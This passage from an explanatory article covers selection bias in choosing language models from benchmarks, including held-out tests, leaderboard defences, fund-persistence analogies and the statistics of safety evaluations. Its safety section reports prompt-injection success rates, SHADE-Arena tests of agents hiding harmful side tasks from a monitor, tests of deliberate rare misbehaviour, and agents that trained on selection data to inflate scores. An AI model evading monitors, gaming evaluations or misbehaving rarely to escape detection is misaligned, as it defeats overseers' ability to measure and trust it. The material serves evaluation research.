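The rule can fail when some scores are more precise than others. Suppose B's 74.0 is the average of five runs, and every other model's score comes from one run. If prediction noise is the larger part of the error, as in the earlier calculation for reruns, B's reliability rises from 0.56 to 0.78. Shrinkage then gives B an expected score of 73.1, compared with 72.6 for A, so the buyer should choose B even though A's observed score is higher.

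Testing models on unequal numbers of tasks has the same effect, as in the earlier example of a 21st model that attempted only 100 tasks. Evaluators sometimes leave such gaps deliberately, because running every model on every task is expensive. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) mentions an evaluation of nine models on nine benchmarks that cost about $40,000.

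Their method gives most of the tasks to the strongest contenders. After trying each model on a few tasks, it gives each new batch to the model with the highest plausible score. It also predicts the answers it hasn't collected from patterns in the other results, and uses real answers to correct the predictions. It needed up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard method to find the best model 95% of the time. But it gives weak-looking models few tasks, and some of them may only have had an unlucky start, so the final table is useful for finding the best model but not for ranking the rest.

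Prior knowledge can also change the choice. Suppose B's developer has a good record on similar work, and before seeing any scores the buyer expected B to be 1 point better than a typical candidate. Shrinkage should then pull B's score towards 71.0 instead of 70.0, which raises B's expected score to 72.7, just above A's. An expected advantage of about 0.8 points is enough to reverse the order. The buyer should write down any such expectation before the test, because it is easy to invent a reason afterwards for preferring a favourite.

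### Letting price, speed and safety decide

When the evidence doesn't show which of the leading models is best, other differences between them may matter more. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, placed 16 of its 39 models in the top tier for answering questions. It concludes that users can choose among them on criteria such as sustainability or transparency without sacrificing quality. That claim is too strong, because the tier includes every model whose error bars overlap with the leader's, and some of those models are probably worse.

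On the buyer's list, picking at random from A to L would give an expected score of about 70.7, nearly 2 points less than choosing A. The buyer should therefore weigh a lower price against the expected drop in score instead of treating all 12 models as equal.

Suppose each failed task costs $5 to fix by hand. Choosing B instead of A means about 3 more failures per 1,000 tasks, which adds less than 2 cents to the average cost of a task. Choosing L instead of A means about 28 more failures, which adds about 14 cents. B is therefore a better buy than A if it is at least 2 cents cheaper per task, while L has to be at least 14 cents cheaper than A.

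The same reasoning applies to speed, privacy and safety. A buyer might rule out any model that takes longer than ten seconds to respond or that fails a safety requirement, then choose the remaining model with the best balance of expected score and price. It helps to set these requirements before seeing the scores, because a buyer who can change them afterwards can justify almost any choice. Safety scores also contain chance errors, so a small lead on a safety test shouldn't decide the choice by itself.

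### What leaderboard operators should publish

The most useful thing a leaderboard operator can publish is a table of every model's score on every task. With it, readers can make paired comparisons, measure how much luck the models share, and list the models that could be the best. The operator can keep the questions secret by replacing them with code numbers. The table should include retired models and show how many times each model ran and which tasks it missed.

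Operators should also disclose how many versions each developer tested. Cohere, some of whose researchers worked on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, proposes requiring developers to disclose every attempt and preventing anyone from withdrawing a submission. Disclosure matters more, but keeping all the results public would also let readers see how similar the attempts were.

Xu and colleagues propose publishing their corrected scores, rank ranges and tiers beside the raw rankings, in a standard report called RULER. An operator who publishes rank ranges should state whether the ranges are valid only individually or all together, and whether they remain valid if people keep checking.

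Some leaderboards publish the chance that each entry would outrank the one below it. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which reports on a competition in detecting false statements made by models that interpret images, gives figures of 0.32 to 0.45 for the top English entries. A higher-scoring entry should normally have a better than even chance of staying ahead, so these figures look more like the chance that the order would reverse. Operators should state clearly what such figures measure.

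Xu and colleagues also offer a rule for choosing the size of a benchmark. The winner's curse among equal models is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. An operator would need roughly 3,700 tasks (500 × 2.7²) to bring the 2.7-point overstatement for 20 equal models on 500 tasks below 1 point.

### What a buyer should record

A buyer can put the essential information in a short note:

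> We ran 20 models once each on the same 500 tasks. Model A had the highest score, 74.6%. After correcting for selection, we expect it to score about 72.6% on similar tasks, with a standard error of 1.8 points. At the 95% level, any of 12 models (A to L) could be the best. We chose model B because it costs 5 cents less per task, and we expect it to score only 0.3 points lower than A.

The note should also link to the task-by-task marks, list any models or prompts the buyer tried and dropped, and include the requirements the buyer set in advance. If a new model appears later, the buyer can run it on the same tasks and add it to the comparison.

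## Confirming a choice on tasks that played no part in it

The buyer expects model A to score about 72.6 on new tasks, below the 74.6 that put it in first place. That estimate depends on assumptions about how much luck the models share and how widely their true scores vary. The buyer can check it by running A on a **held-out set**, a set of tasks that played no part in the choice. A's luck on those tasks is as likely to be bad as good, so its score there needs no correction for selection.

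A held-out set gives this protection only once. Suppose A does badly on the new tasks, and the buyer then tests B on them, then C, and so on through all 12 models that could be the best. If the 12 were equally good, the highest new score would be about 2.4 points too high on average. The held-out set would then be a **selection set**, the tasks used to make a choice.

### How inflation builds up on reused tasks

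Developers usually revise a prompt repeatedly, scoring each version on the same tasks and keeping a change if the score rises. The changes they keep tend to be the ones that were lucky on those tasks, and because the tasks stay the same, later scores still include that luck.

Hu and Tang measured this build-up in experiments on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on the selection set. The researchers also scored the results on 600 held-out items. They fixed their hypotheses in writing before the runs began and ran each setting eight times with small Qwen models.

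The final score was 13 to 20 points above the held-out accuracy with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256. The next table shows how this inflation grew, after subtracting any that the starting instructions already had.

| Selection items | Rounds 1–3 (points) | Rounds 4–10 (points) | Rounds 11–20 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

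The growth slows, possibly because a lucky version is hard to beat. If the current version's score is 10 points too high, a new version that is truly 5 points better will usually score lower, and the loop will reject it. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in", although their experiments don't isolate it from other causes.

In one setting, the model sorted messages from bank customers by topic. Its score on the 16 items used for selection rose by 12.5 points, while its held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. Prompt optimisers that developers already use have the same problem. GEPA, which improves a prompt using examples of its failures, showed gains of 25 points on two tasks when it started from its own best prompt and chose among new ones with 16 items. The real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

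### Why stricter acceptance rules didn't help

Hu and Tang compared the "greedy" rule, which accepts any improvement however small, with several rules that require stronger evidence. One rule chose a version on half of the selection items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Another used an earlier pilot run to estimate how likely a change was to help. With 16 items, these two rules had held-out scores 1.6 and 2.1 points lower than the greedy rule, although neither difference was statistically significant.

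Greedy acceptance exaggerates progress, but a rule that required a significant improvement at the 5% level did much worse on TREC, a task in which the model classifies questions by the kind of answer they need. With the larger model and 16 items, the stricter rule accepted one change in eight runs, while the greedy rule accepted 19. The stricter rule finished 12.3 points behind because even a large improvement is rarely significant on 16 items.

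Using more selection items reduced the inflation in every setting, but it produced better instructions only in some. On TREC, going from 16 items to 256 raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On school maths problems, it made no clear difference.

The reported gain is easier to correct. Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used, which took a tenth as much evaluation as the loop itself did with 16 selection items. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the average real gain was only 6.2 points, so a 64-item check can expose a greatly exaggerated claim without showing whether a modest one is true. The buyer's shortlist has about the same amount of noise, because a standard error of 2.05 points on 500 tasks becomes 5.7 points on 64.

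### Policies that "improve" shuffled data

A choice can also look good because it is scored on the same runs used to make it. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) found this in results from SkillsBench, a benchmark for agent skills. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that a coding agent can load when needed. SkillsBench runs each task with and without the relevant skill, usually three times each.

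Skills raised the average score by 17.6 points, but in 206 of 1,531 comparisons the agent did worse with the skill. That suggests loading a skill only when the agent does badly without it. Zhang and Long tested several such policies by replaying the recorded runs, and three beat always loading the skill, by 1.7 to 2.8 points.

The researchers then shuffled the labels that said which runs had used a skill. Skills could not have any effect in the shuffled data, yet the same three policies gained 3.5 to 6.1 points. When the researchers scored the policies on runs withheld from them, none of the three gained significantly, and the 95% intervals ruled out gains of 1 point or more.

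They explain this with an agent that passes a task 70% of the time with or without the skill. Its chance of passing all three runs without the skill is 0.7³, or 34%. When that happens, the policy skips the skill and the replay gives the policy a score of 100%, although the agent's true pass rate is 70%. Over many such tasks, the policy appears to gain 0.34 × 30, or about 10 points.

The shuffled gains show that the replay can produce gains of this size when there is nothing to find. They don't measure how much luck was in the original replay, because shuffling also spreads the skills' real successes across both groups and makes the scores noisier. A company can run the same check on a system that chooses a model for each question, by shuffling the models' names within each question. If the system still shows a gain, its reported gain isn't evidence that it chooses well.

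Zhang and Long also show that it matters what is held out. Some of their policies learned from one group of comparisons and made decisions about another. This is normally a sound precaution, but it didn't help here because each decision was still scored on the same lucky runs used to make it.

### Leaderboards that reveal only clear improvements

Many teams use the same public leaderboard to select models, and its scores can leak information about the answers. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a simple way to exploit this. A participant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above average, and answers each question by majority vote among them.

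Suppose the leaderboard has 500 true/false questions and the participant makes 500 random submissions. The best will score about 57% by luck, but the majority vote will score about 71%, because each submission it includes matches the correct answers slightly more often than chance. On new questions, the majority vote would still score 50%. As the number of submissions k grows, the error from independent attempts grows roughly with √(log k), but under this attack it grows with √k. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the difference as exponential.

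Blum and Hardt's defence, the **Ladder**, gives participants less to work with:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden tasks.
2. If it beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, publish its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, show the previous best score again.

Scores can't exceed 100%, so with a margin of 2 points the published best can rise at most about 50 times, however many submissions arrive. Most submissions therefore reveal almost nothing. Another version needs no fixed margin and instead requires a submission to beat the published best by more than one standard error of the paired difference. For the buyer's 500 tasks, that is about 2 points, or ten tasks.

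When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the official one. This shows that the method does little harm to an honest contest, but it gives less evidence of the method's benefit, since that contest had little overfitting to prevent. The Ladder is also less effective against participants with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of tasks needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

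*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a version that reveals only whether a submission is a new best. AI research agents given only this answer built models as good as those built by agents that saw the full score. For up to 50 submissions and seven improvements on 5,000 examples, the method's basic formula guarantees that the last score is within 4.7 points of the truth. On 500 tasks, that margin grows to about 15 points, so a small benchmark still needs a separate held-out set.

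### Ranking funds in one period and measuring them in the next

Fund researchers can't generate new returns on demand, so they wait for them. In a **persistence test**, they rank funds by their returns in one period and measure the same funds in the next. If the ranking reflects skill, the earlier winners should stay ahead.

In the best-known test, from 1997, Mark Carhart found that funds with high returns in one year tended to have higher returns in the next, but that known market risks and the funds' expenses explained almost all of this. The main exception was that the worst funds continued to do badly. Lan and Du (2014), in *A Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing Procedure with Application to Mutual Fund Selection*, conclude that there is still no clear evidence of persistence. They also repeat Fama and French's objection that a ranking on short-term returns may be largely noise, in which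 case it would not persist even if some managers were skilled.

Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, give recent figures for American funds that invest in large companies.

| Starting group | Test | Share that passed | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half in 2021 | In the top half in each of the next four years | 4.5% | 6.25% |
| Top half in 2023 | In the top half in each of the next two years | 49% | 25% |
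| Top quarter in 2023 | In the top quarter in each of the next two years | 29% | 6.25% |

Luck doesn't explain the scorecard's other two results or the reversals in performance, although the scorecard presents the five-year result as evidence that success is mostly luck. Of the funds in the bottom quarter for 2020 to 2022, 49% were in the top quarter for 2023 to 2025, compared with 6% of the earlier top quarter. If returns were pure luck, both shares would be close to 25%. A more likely explanation is that funds with similar holdings rise and fall together when the market changes direction.

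According to the scorecard, fewer than half of the winners over one five-year period won again in the next. Among large-company funds, 40% of the top half stayed there, 35% fell to the bottom half, and the other 25% merged, closed or changed style. Of the funds that could still be ranked, slightly more than half stayed in the top half.

The result of a persistence test therefore depends both on whether the winners were lucky and on whether conditions stayed the same. A model buyer can separate the two by drawing the new tasks from the same source as the old ones.

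### Persistence tests for models

The cheapest version needs no new tasks. The buyer splits the 500 tasks in half at random, scores all 20 models on each half and calculates the correlation r between the two sets of scores. The buyer then averages r over many splits. The reliability of the full benchmark is

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If the assumptions behind the shortlist are right, r should be about 0.39, which gives the reliability of 0.56 used to correct A's score. A much lower r would mean A's score needs a larger correction. With only 20 models, r is a rough estimate, but it doesn't depend on an assumed correlation between the models' marks.

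Bailey and colleagues devised a related measure for investment strategies, called the **probability of backtest overfitting**. A backtest is a trial of a strategy on past prices. Applied to models, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the tasks into 16 equal blocks.
2. Choose eight blocks and find the model that scores highest on them.
3. Find that model's rank on the other eight blocks.
4. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks.
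5. Report how often the winner finishes in the bottom half on the blocks that didn't choose it.

If all the models were equally good, this would happen about half the time. On the buyer's shortlist, it should happen about one time in five, so coming first on half of the tasks is informative but far from conclusive.

Splitting old tasks can't reveal a problem that affects both halves. If a developer trained a model on all 500 tasks, or spent months tuning a prompt on them, the model's scores on the two halves will be similar, and both will be too high. The buyer then needs tasks that the developer has never seen. Tasks written after a model's training ended are safe from contamination, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones. Writing one large pool of tasks and hiding a random part of it from the start keeps the hidden tasks similar in difficulty to the rest.

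Two separate lists of tasks can still share some tasks. Hu and Tang found that 12 TREC questions in their held-out set also appeared word for word in the pool they drew selection items from. Removing them didn't change the conclusions, but the buyer should check for duplicates before relying on a held-out score.

### Why older benchmarks overfitted so little

Researchers long worried that years of reuse had made the standard machine-learning benchmarks worthless. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade. They built new test sets by following the original procedures, with the same sources and labelling instructions, then ran a decade's worth of image classifiers on them.

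Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. The newer models lost the least. If developers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newer ones should have lost the most, because they came after more years of tuning. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test to about 1.7. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the new images, the models got almost exactly their original scores.

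Kaggle contests gave a similar result. Participants see a public ranking throughout a contest, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the winner. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had said that comparing the public ranking with the final results often revealed significant overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) systematically compared them in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

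Researchers have proposed several reasons:

- **People use little of the feedback.** Blum and Hardt suggest that many developers check only whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best, which is roughly what the Ladder would tell them.
- **Models resemble one another.** *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that similar models offer fewer independent chances to be lucky, for the same reason that near-copies count as less than a full attempt each.
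- **Many possible answers make guessing harder.** *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that reuse does less damage when a test has many possible labels. The majority-vote attack would also fail on most coding tasks, because random answers never pass.
- **Good methods are simple to describe.** Bertran and colleagues argue that a recipe of a few words has no room for the peculiarities of a test set.

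Bertran and colleagues tested the last idea in 2026 with research agents built on Claude. The agents spent up to several hundred rounds improving models on eight datasets, and their scores on the selection data stayed close to their held-out scores throughout. A second agent then received a summary of at most 32 tokens and the training data, but not the selection data. In 38 of 41 cases, it matched the first agent's results within a 5% tolerance.

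The result changed when the researchers gave the agents the selection examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the score on the selection data was more than 10% better than the held-out score, often because the agents had trained on the examples. Second agents with short summaries couldn't reproduce any of these 38 gains, and they failed to match six of the other 64 results, so the method detects overfitting, though only roughly.

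A 2025 analysis of ordinary machine-learning models, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, was also fairly reassuring. In about 60% of searches for the best settings, the final model was at least as good as any the search had found earlier. Scoring each setting on several different splits of the data reduced the problem of ending with a worse one.

These findings seem to contradict Hu and Tang's, but the size of the selection sets explains much of the difference. ImageNet's had 50,000 images, so at 80% accuracy the standard error is about 0.2 points, and even the best of 200 equally accurate, independent models would score only half a point too high. Most of Bertran and colleagues' selection sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, while Hu and Tang's had 16 to 256. A benchmark of 500 tasks is much closer to Hu and Tang's range, so ImageNet's good record is a reason to trust large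 differences between models but not a 1-point lead on a small test.

### Why a score falls on new tasks

If A scores less than 74.6 on the held-out tasks, the cause may be luck, contamination or harder tasks, which affect the 20 models in different ways.

| Cause | Which models fall | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the first ranking | Those near the top, while those near the bottom tend to rise | Predictable in advance, about 2 points for A |
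| Contamination | Those that trained on the old tasks, wherever they ranked | Any size, often different for each developer |
| Harder new tasks | All of them | Similar for models of similar ability |

The buyer can't tell these causes apart by running only A. Suppose A falls from 74.6 to 68.6 and the average of the 20 models falls from 70.0 to 66.0. Harder tasks probably account for 4 of the 6 points A lost. The other 2 are the luck that shrinkage predicted, which leaves A 2.6 points above the average, as expected.

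A fall much larger than predicted suggests contamination or tuning on the old tasks. With 500 new tasks, luck becomes a poor explanation if a model that the buyer suspected in advance falls about 3.6 points further than predicted. If the buyer instead searches all 20 models for the biggest fall, the threshold is about 5.5 points. A model released before the old tasks became public is a useful control, because it can't have been trained on them. If it falls as far as the newer models, the new tasks are probably harder.

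If running all 20 models again costs too much, the buyer can run only A, a few models from the middle of the table and the current model.

### How many new tasks the buyer needs

A small held-out set can't confirm A's expected score precisely. On 500 fresh tasks of the same difficulty, A should score about 72.6. The standard error of that prediction is about 2.7 points, which includes both uncertainty about A's true score and the luck of the new draw, so any result from 67 to 78 would be consistent with it.

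The buyer can still use the earlier evidence by correcting A's first score for selection and then averaging it with the new score, giving more weight to the more precise of the two. If A scored 71.0 on the 500 fresh tasks, the combined estimate would be 71.9, with a standard error of 1.3 points.

Showing that A is better than the current model takes many more tasks. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number is

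n = ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / gap )²

where 1.96 sets the significance level, 0.84 sets the power, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between two models' marks on one task. For the shortlist, σ is 2.05 × √500, or about 45.8 points.

| True gap (points) | Fresh tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 4.6 | 780 |
| 3.0 | 1,800 |
| 2.6 | 2,400 |
| 2.0 | 4,100 |
| 1.0 | 16,500 |

Model A led the current model by 4.6 points in the first test, but the expected gap after correction is 2.6 points. A buyer who planned for a 4.6-point gap would prepare 780 tasks and have only about a 35% chance of detecting a 2.6-point gap. With 500 tasks, the chance would be about 25%.

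Planning for a 2-point gap, which requires 4,100 tasks, leaves some room for A's advantage to be smaller than expected. The number of tasks falls to about 3,200 if the buyer tests only whether A is better, not whether it is worse. Running both models five times per task would reduce it from 4,100 to about 1,500, if prediction noise is as large a part of the error as in most of Wang's comparisons. That requires nearly twice as many model runs, but it is worthwhile when a new task costs much more to write than to run.

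Some gaps between models are too small to be worth a confirmation test. The expected gap between A and B, for example, is about 0.3 points, and detecting it would take well over 100,000 tasks.

Before running the held-out tasks, the buyer should write down which models to test and what result would change the decision. For example, the buyer might switch to A only if it scores at least 1 point higher than the current model, because a smaller gain wouldn't justify the cost of switching. Afterwards, the buyer can add these tasks to the selection set for the next purchase, but will need new ones to confirm that choice.

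## Selection and chance in safety evaluations

Safety tests often count failures, such as harmful answers or successful attacks, so a lucky model has a lower count than it should. A developer who picks the variant with the fewest failures will usually understate how often it fails. Luck can also make a model look too dangerous. If a tester tries many ways of drawing out a harmful ability and reports the most successful one, the result will tend to exceed what the model typically does. That result may still be a good guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, so the right correction depends on whether the test is meant to measure typical behavior or what such an attacker could do.

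### Averages, worst cases and thresholds

| Target | Example | Figure to report | How selection misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average behaviour | How often does the model give harmful answers in ordinary use? | The failure rate over all prompts and runs | The safest-looking variant's rate is too low, and the worst run's rate is too high |
| Worst case | Can an attacker with 200 tries succeed? | The chance of at least one success in 200 tries | An average over the tries hides the danger |
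| Threshold | Does the model fail on less than 1% of prompts? | A bound on the true rate | With enough variants, one will probably pass by luck |

If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 2% of the time on each try therefore has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries.

Attacks work better in some scenarios than in others, so testers need to measure both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports both for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against an earlier model, Claude Opus 5,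 with reasoning on and without extra safeguards, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios. The average alone doesn't show that the weakness was concentrated in some scenarios, but if all of them had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts each would have broken nearly all of them.

Attack success rates per attempt and per scenario can rank models differently. In 14 scenarios where an agent operates a computer, two of 2,800 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, in two different scenarios. Five succeeded against Opus 5 with reasoning on, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore had the lower rate per attempt and Opus 5 the lower rate per scenario, although Anthropic notes that the difference per attempt is indistinguishable from noise.

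The best of many attempts matters most when the attacker can recognise a success. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design and analyse RNA sequences eight times and compared its average performance with that of 57 skilled people. In one attempt, the model predicted the sequences' behaviour better than the top person did. If a user could check the results in a laboratory, the best attempt would be a closer guide to the risk than the average. A user who couldn't tell good results from bad would get something nearer the average. The top person's score was also the best of many, so it probably reflected luck as well as skill. Requiring the model's average to beat that score makes the test less likely to flag a risk.

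Searching for the most dangerous prompt produces two errors in opposite directions. SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic searched automatically for instructions that worked well in this test and reported each model's best result. Because of luck, that result is probably somewhat too high for the chosen instructions, but the search may also have missed instructions that work even better. Rerunning the chosen instructions would correct for the luck but would not find the missed ones.

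### The safest-looking of ten variants

Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model, each with a true failure rate of 2%, and tests each on 200 prompts, with independent results. A typical variant fails four times, but the one with the fewest failures has an average observed failure rate of 0.65%, less than a third of its true rate.

A single variant has an 8.9% chance of showing one failure or none. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

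1 − (1 − 0.089)^10 = 61%

The problem is just as serious if the developer has a fixed standard for release. Suppose a variant passes if it fails on at most 1% of the prompts, or two out of 200. A variant with a true failure rate of 2% passes about 24% of the time. With ten such variants, at least one passes 93% of the time, although all ten have true failure rates above the 1% limit.

These figures assume that the variants' results are independent and their true rates are equal. If the variants are near-copies, their results tend to move together, so luck affects the winner's result less. If the true rates differ, shrinkage (pulling the winner's observed rate toward the group average) gives a better estimate of its true rate. The count of variants should include every system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and filter setting the developer tried.

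### What zero failures can show

A clean record doesn't mean that the true failure rate is zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives a 5% chance of a clean record is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no unsafe responses to 200 test prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of unsafe responses is about 1.5%. This bound applies to a variant chosen before the test. If a developer tested ten variants that each had a true rate of 1.5%, at least one would give no unsafe responses about 40% of the time, and the developer would wrongly conclude that its rate was below 1.5%.

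With Bonferroni's correction for K variants, the bound after zero failures becomes

p ≈ (3 + ln K)/n

which is about 2.6% for the best of ten variants on 200 prompts.

| Failures on 200 prompts | Upper bound, variant chosen in advance | Upper bound, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 4.6% |

The developer would need about 350 prompts per variant, and no failures by the winner, to bring the bound for the best of ten back to 1.5%. It takes fewer prompts to choose a variant first and then test only that one on 200 fresh ones. If it has no failures there, the ordinary 3/n bound applies.

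The number of prompts is often too small for the claim a developer wants to make. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests attacks on agents through the instructions and scripts they load, has 155 cases in 30 categories, or about five per category. With five cases, the approximation 3/n no longer works, and the exact upper bound on the attack success rate after zero successful attacks is 45%. *SkillSafetyBench* sensibly reports counts with their denominators and doesn't treat the results as a precise ranking of categories.

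Repeated attempts at one scenario don't count as new scenarios. Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 110 browser scenarios with its strongest safeguards on, and no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If the 1,100 attempts are treated as independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.3%. The upper bound on the share of new scenarios the attacker could break is about 2.7%, because only 110 scenarios were tested.

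A percentage reported without a margin of error can hide how uncertain the result is. On 300 harmful prompts about elections, Anthropic reports a harmless-response rate of 100% for Claude Mythos 5, with no margin, and 99.67% ± 0.66% for Mythos 5.1. The second interval extends above 100%, the highest possible rate. If each prompt ran once, the upper bounds on the two failure rates are about 1% and 1.6%, so the results are hard to tell apart.

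Rare failures matter because deployment involves far more use than testing. Anthropic tested whether models could deliberately take an action 1% of the time, since a model that misbehaved only rarely might pass every test. In three of the settings, Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 samples, which puts its rate under those conditions below about 0.075%. A set of 4,000 samples would miss a behaviour with a true rate of 0.01% about two times in three, but the behaviour would occur about 100 times in a million uses. Ruling out a 0.01% rate would take about 30,000 samples without a failure.

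### When a correction hides a hazard

Correcting for many comparisons makes any claim harder to establish. This protects users when a developer has to show that a model is safe, as in the calculation for the best of ten variants. But when a tester has to show that a model is dangerous, the correction can make the tester miss a real hazard, much as the test Fama and French used on funds missed real skill.

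Suppose a tester checks a model for 16 kinds of harm, with 200 prompts for each, and considers a failure rate of 2% acceptable. At the 5% significance level, the tester flags any kind of harm with at least eight failures. Bonferroni's correction for 16 tests raises that threshold to 11. If the true failure rate for one kind of harm is 5%, the uncorrected test detects the problem 79% of the time and the corrected test only 42%.

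The next table is for the case where the other 15 rates are exactly 2%. Total loss is given in units of one false alarm, which might mean a few days of extra checking.

| Failures needed for an alarm | Expected false alarms | Chance of missing the hazard | Expected cost if a miss costs 10 | Expected cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6 | 3% | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 12% | 2.9 | 14.0 |
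| 8 | 0.7 | 21% | 2.9 | 22.1 |
| 11 | 0.04 | 58% | 5.9 | 58.3 |

If missing the hazard is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the tester should require seven or eight failures before raising an alarm. If it is 100 times as bad, five is better, even though the tester should expect five or six false alarms. This assumes there is one hazard to find. If only one model in ten had such a hazard, both ratios would have to be about ten times as high to justify the same thresholds.

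Harvey and Liu's 2020 method for weighing false discoveries against missed ones offers a rule of thumb. If a bad pick costs an investor ten times as much as a missed opportunity, the target is one false discovery per ten misses. In safety testing, a missed hazard is usually worse than a false alarm, so a tester who considers it ten times as bad might aim for ten false alarms per missed hazard. In the table, raising an alarm at seven failures comes closest to that ratio, with about 13 false alarms per missed hazard, and its total cost is among the lowest.

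The best cut-off also depends on how many real effects the tester expects. For a set of 484 investment strategies, Harvey and Liu assumed that 10% were genuine and aimed for one false discovery per five misses. This gave a cut-off of 2.6 standard errors, between the common choices of 2 and 3. A safety tester has to make a similar assumption about how common hazards are, and should check how much the cut-off changes if that assumption is wrong.

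For safety work, the share of real hazards found is more informative than Harvey and Liu's rate of misses, which is the share of rejected candidates that were actually good. If a test finds three of the five skilled managers in a group of 100, two of the 97 it rejects are skilled, so the rate is 2.1%. If it finds three of five among 1,000, the rate falls to 0.2%, which Harvey and Liu consider a better performance. That is reasonable for fund selection, but a developer could lower the rate by adding hundreds of tests for harms the model never causes, while still missing the same hazards.

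Testers can estimate that share by planting known problems. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used added instructions to give a model one of 36 personalities, then compared its answers with those of the unchanged model. Their method uses some prompts to propose differences and others to test them, with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% to limit false alarms. It found the planted personality in every run. A personality that affects most answers is much easier to detect than a failure on one prompt in 10,000, so testers should also plant rare problems.

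A developer who wants to claim that a change does not make a model less safe should set a margin in advance, as in an equivalence test. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) chose 2 percentage points before testing whether scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent, affected safety scores. Two scaffolds each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. However, an average can hide larger effects. Under another scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

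### How much safety rankings depend on the test

Safety tests often require judging whether an answer is harmful, which gives developers more choices than a test with clear right answers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on the prompts from five safety benchmarks and scored the answers with all five benchmarks' methods. They used the same recorded answers throughout, so differences between scoring methods did not come from rerunning the models.

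On one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the original scoring method marked 97% of answers as unsafe, while the other four methods marked between 12% and 45% of the same answers unsafe. Changing the scoring method generally moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts (typical standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 points, respectively). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because the sample was small.

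The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved. One model trained for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes a similar pattern for six models and 12 wordings of a judge's instructions. For requests involving copyright, the wording alone changed the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 39.6 points. A developer who chose the wording after seeing the results could make a model look much safer without changing the model.

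*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that small models changed rank on several safety tests when ambiguous answers were counted differently. Rankings were steadier on Simple Safety Tests, where fewer answers were ambiguous.

A single combined safety score may reveal little about a model's safety. Gringras ran more than 60,000 evaluations of six leading models on four safety benchmarks and estimated the reliability of a combined score at 0.25. The 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be nearly useless or quite reliable. Switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form also changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. The two forms used different scoring methods, so this gap does not show that the models became safer or more dangerous.

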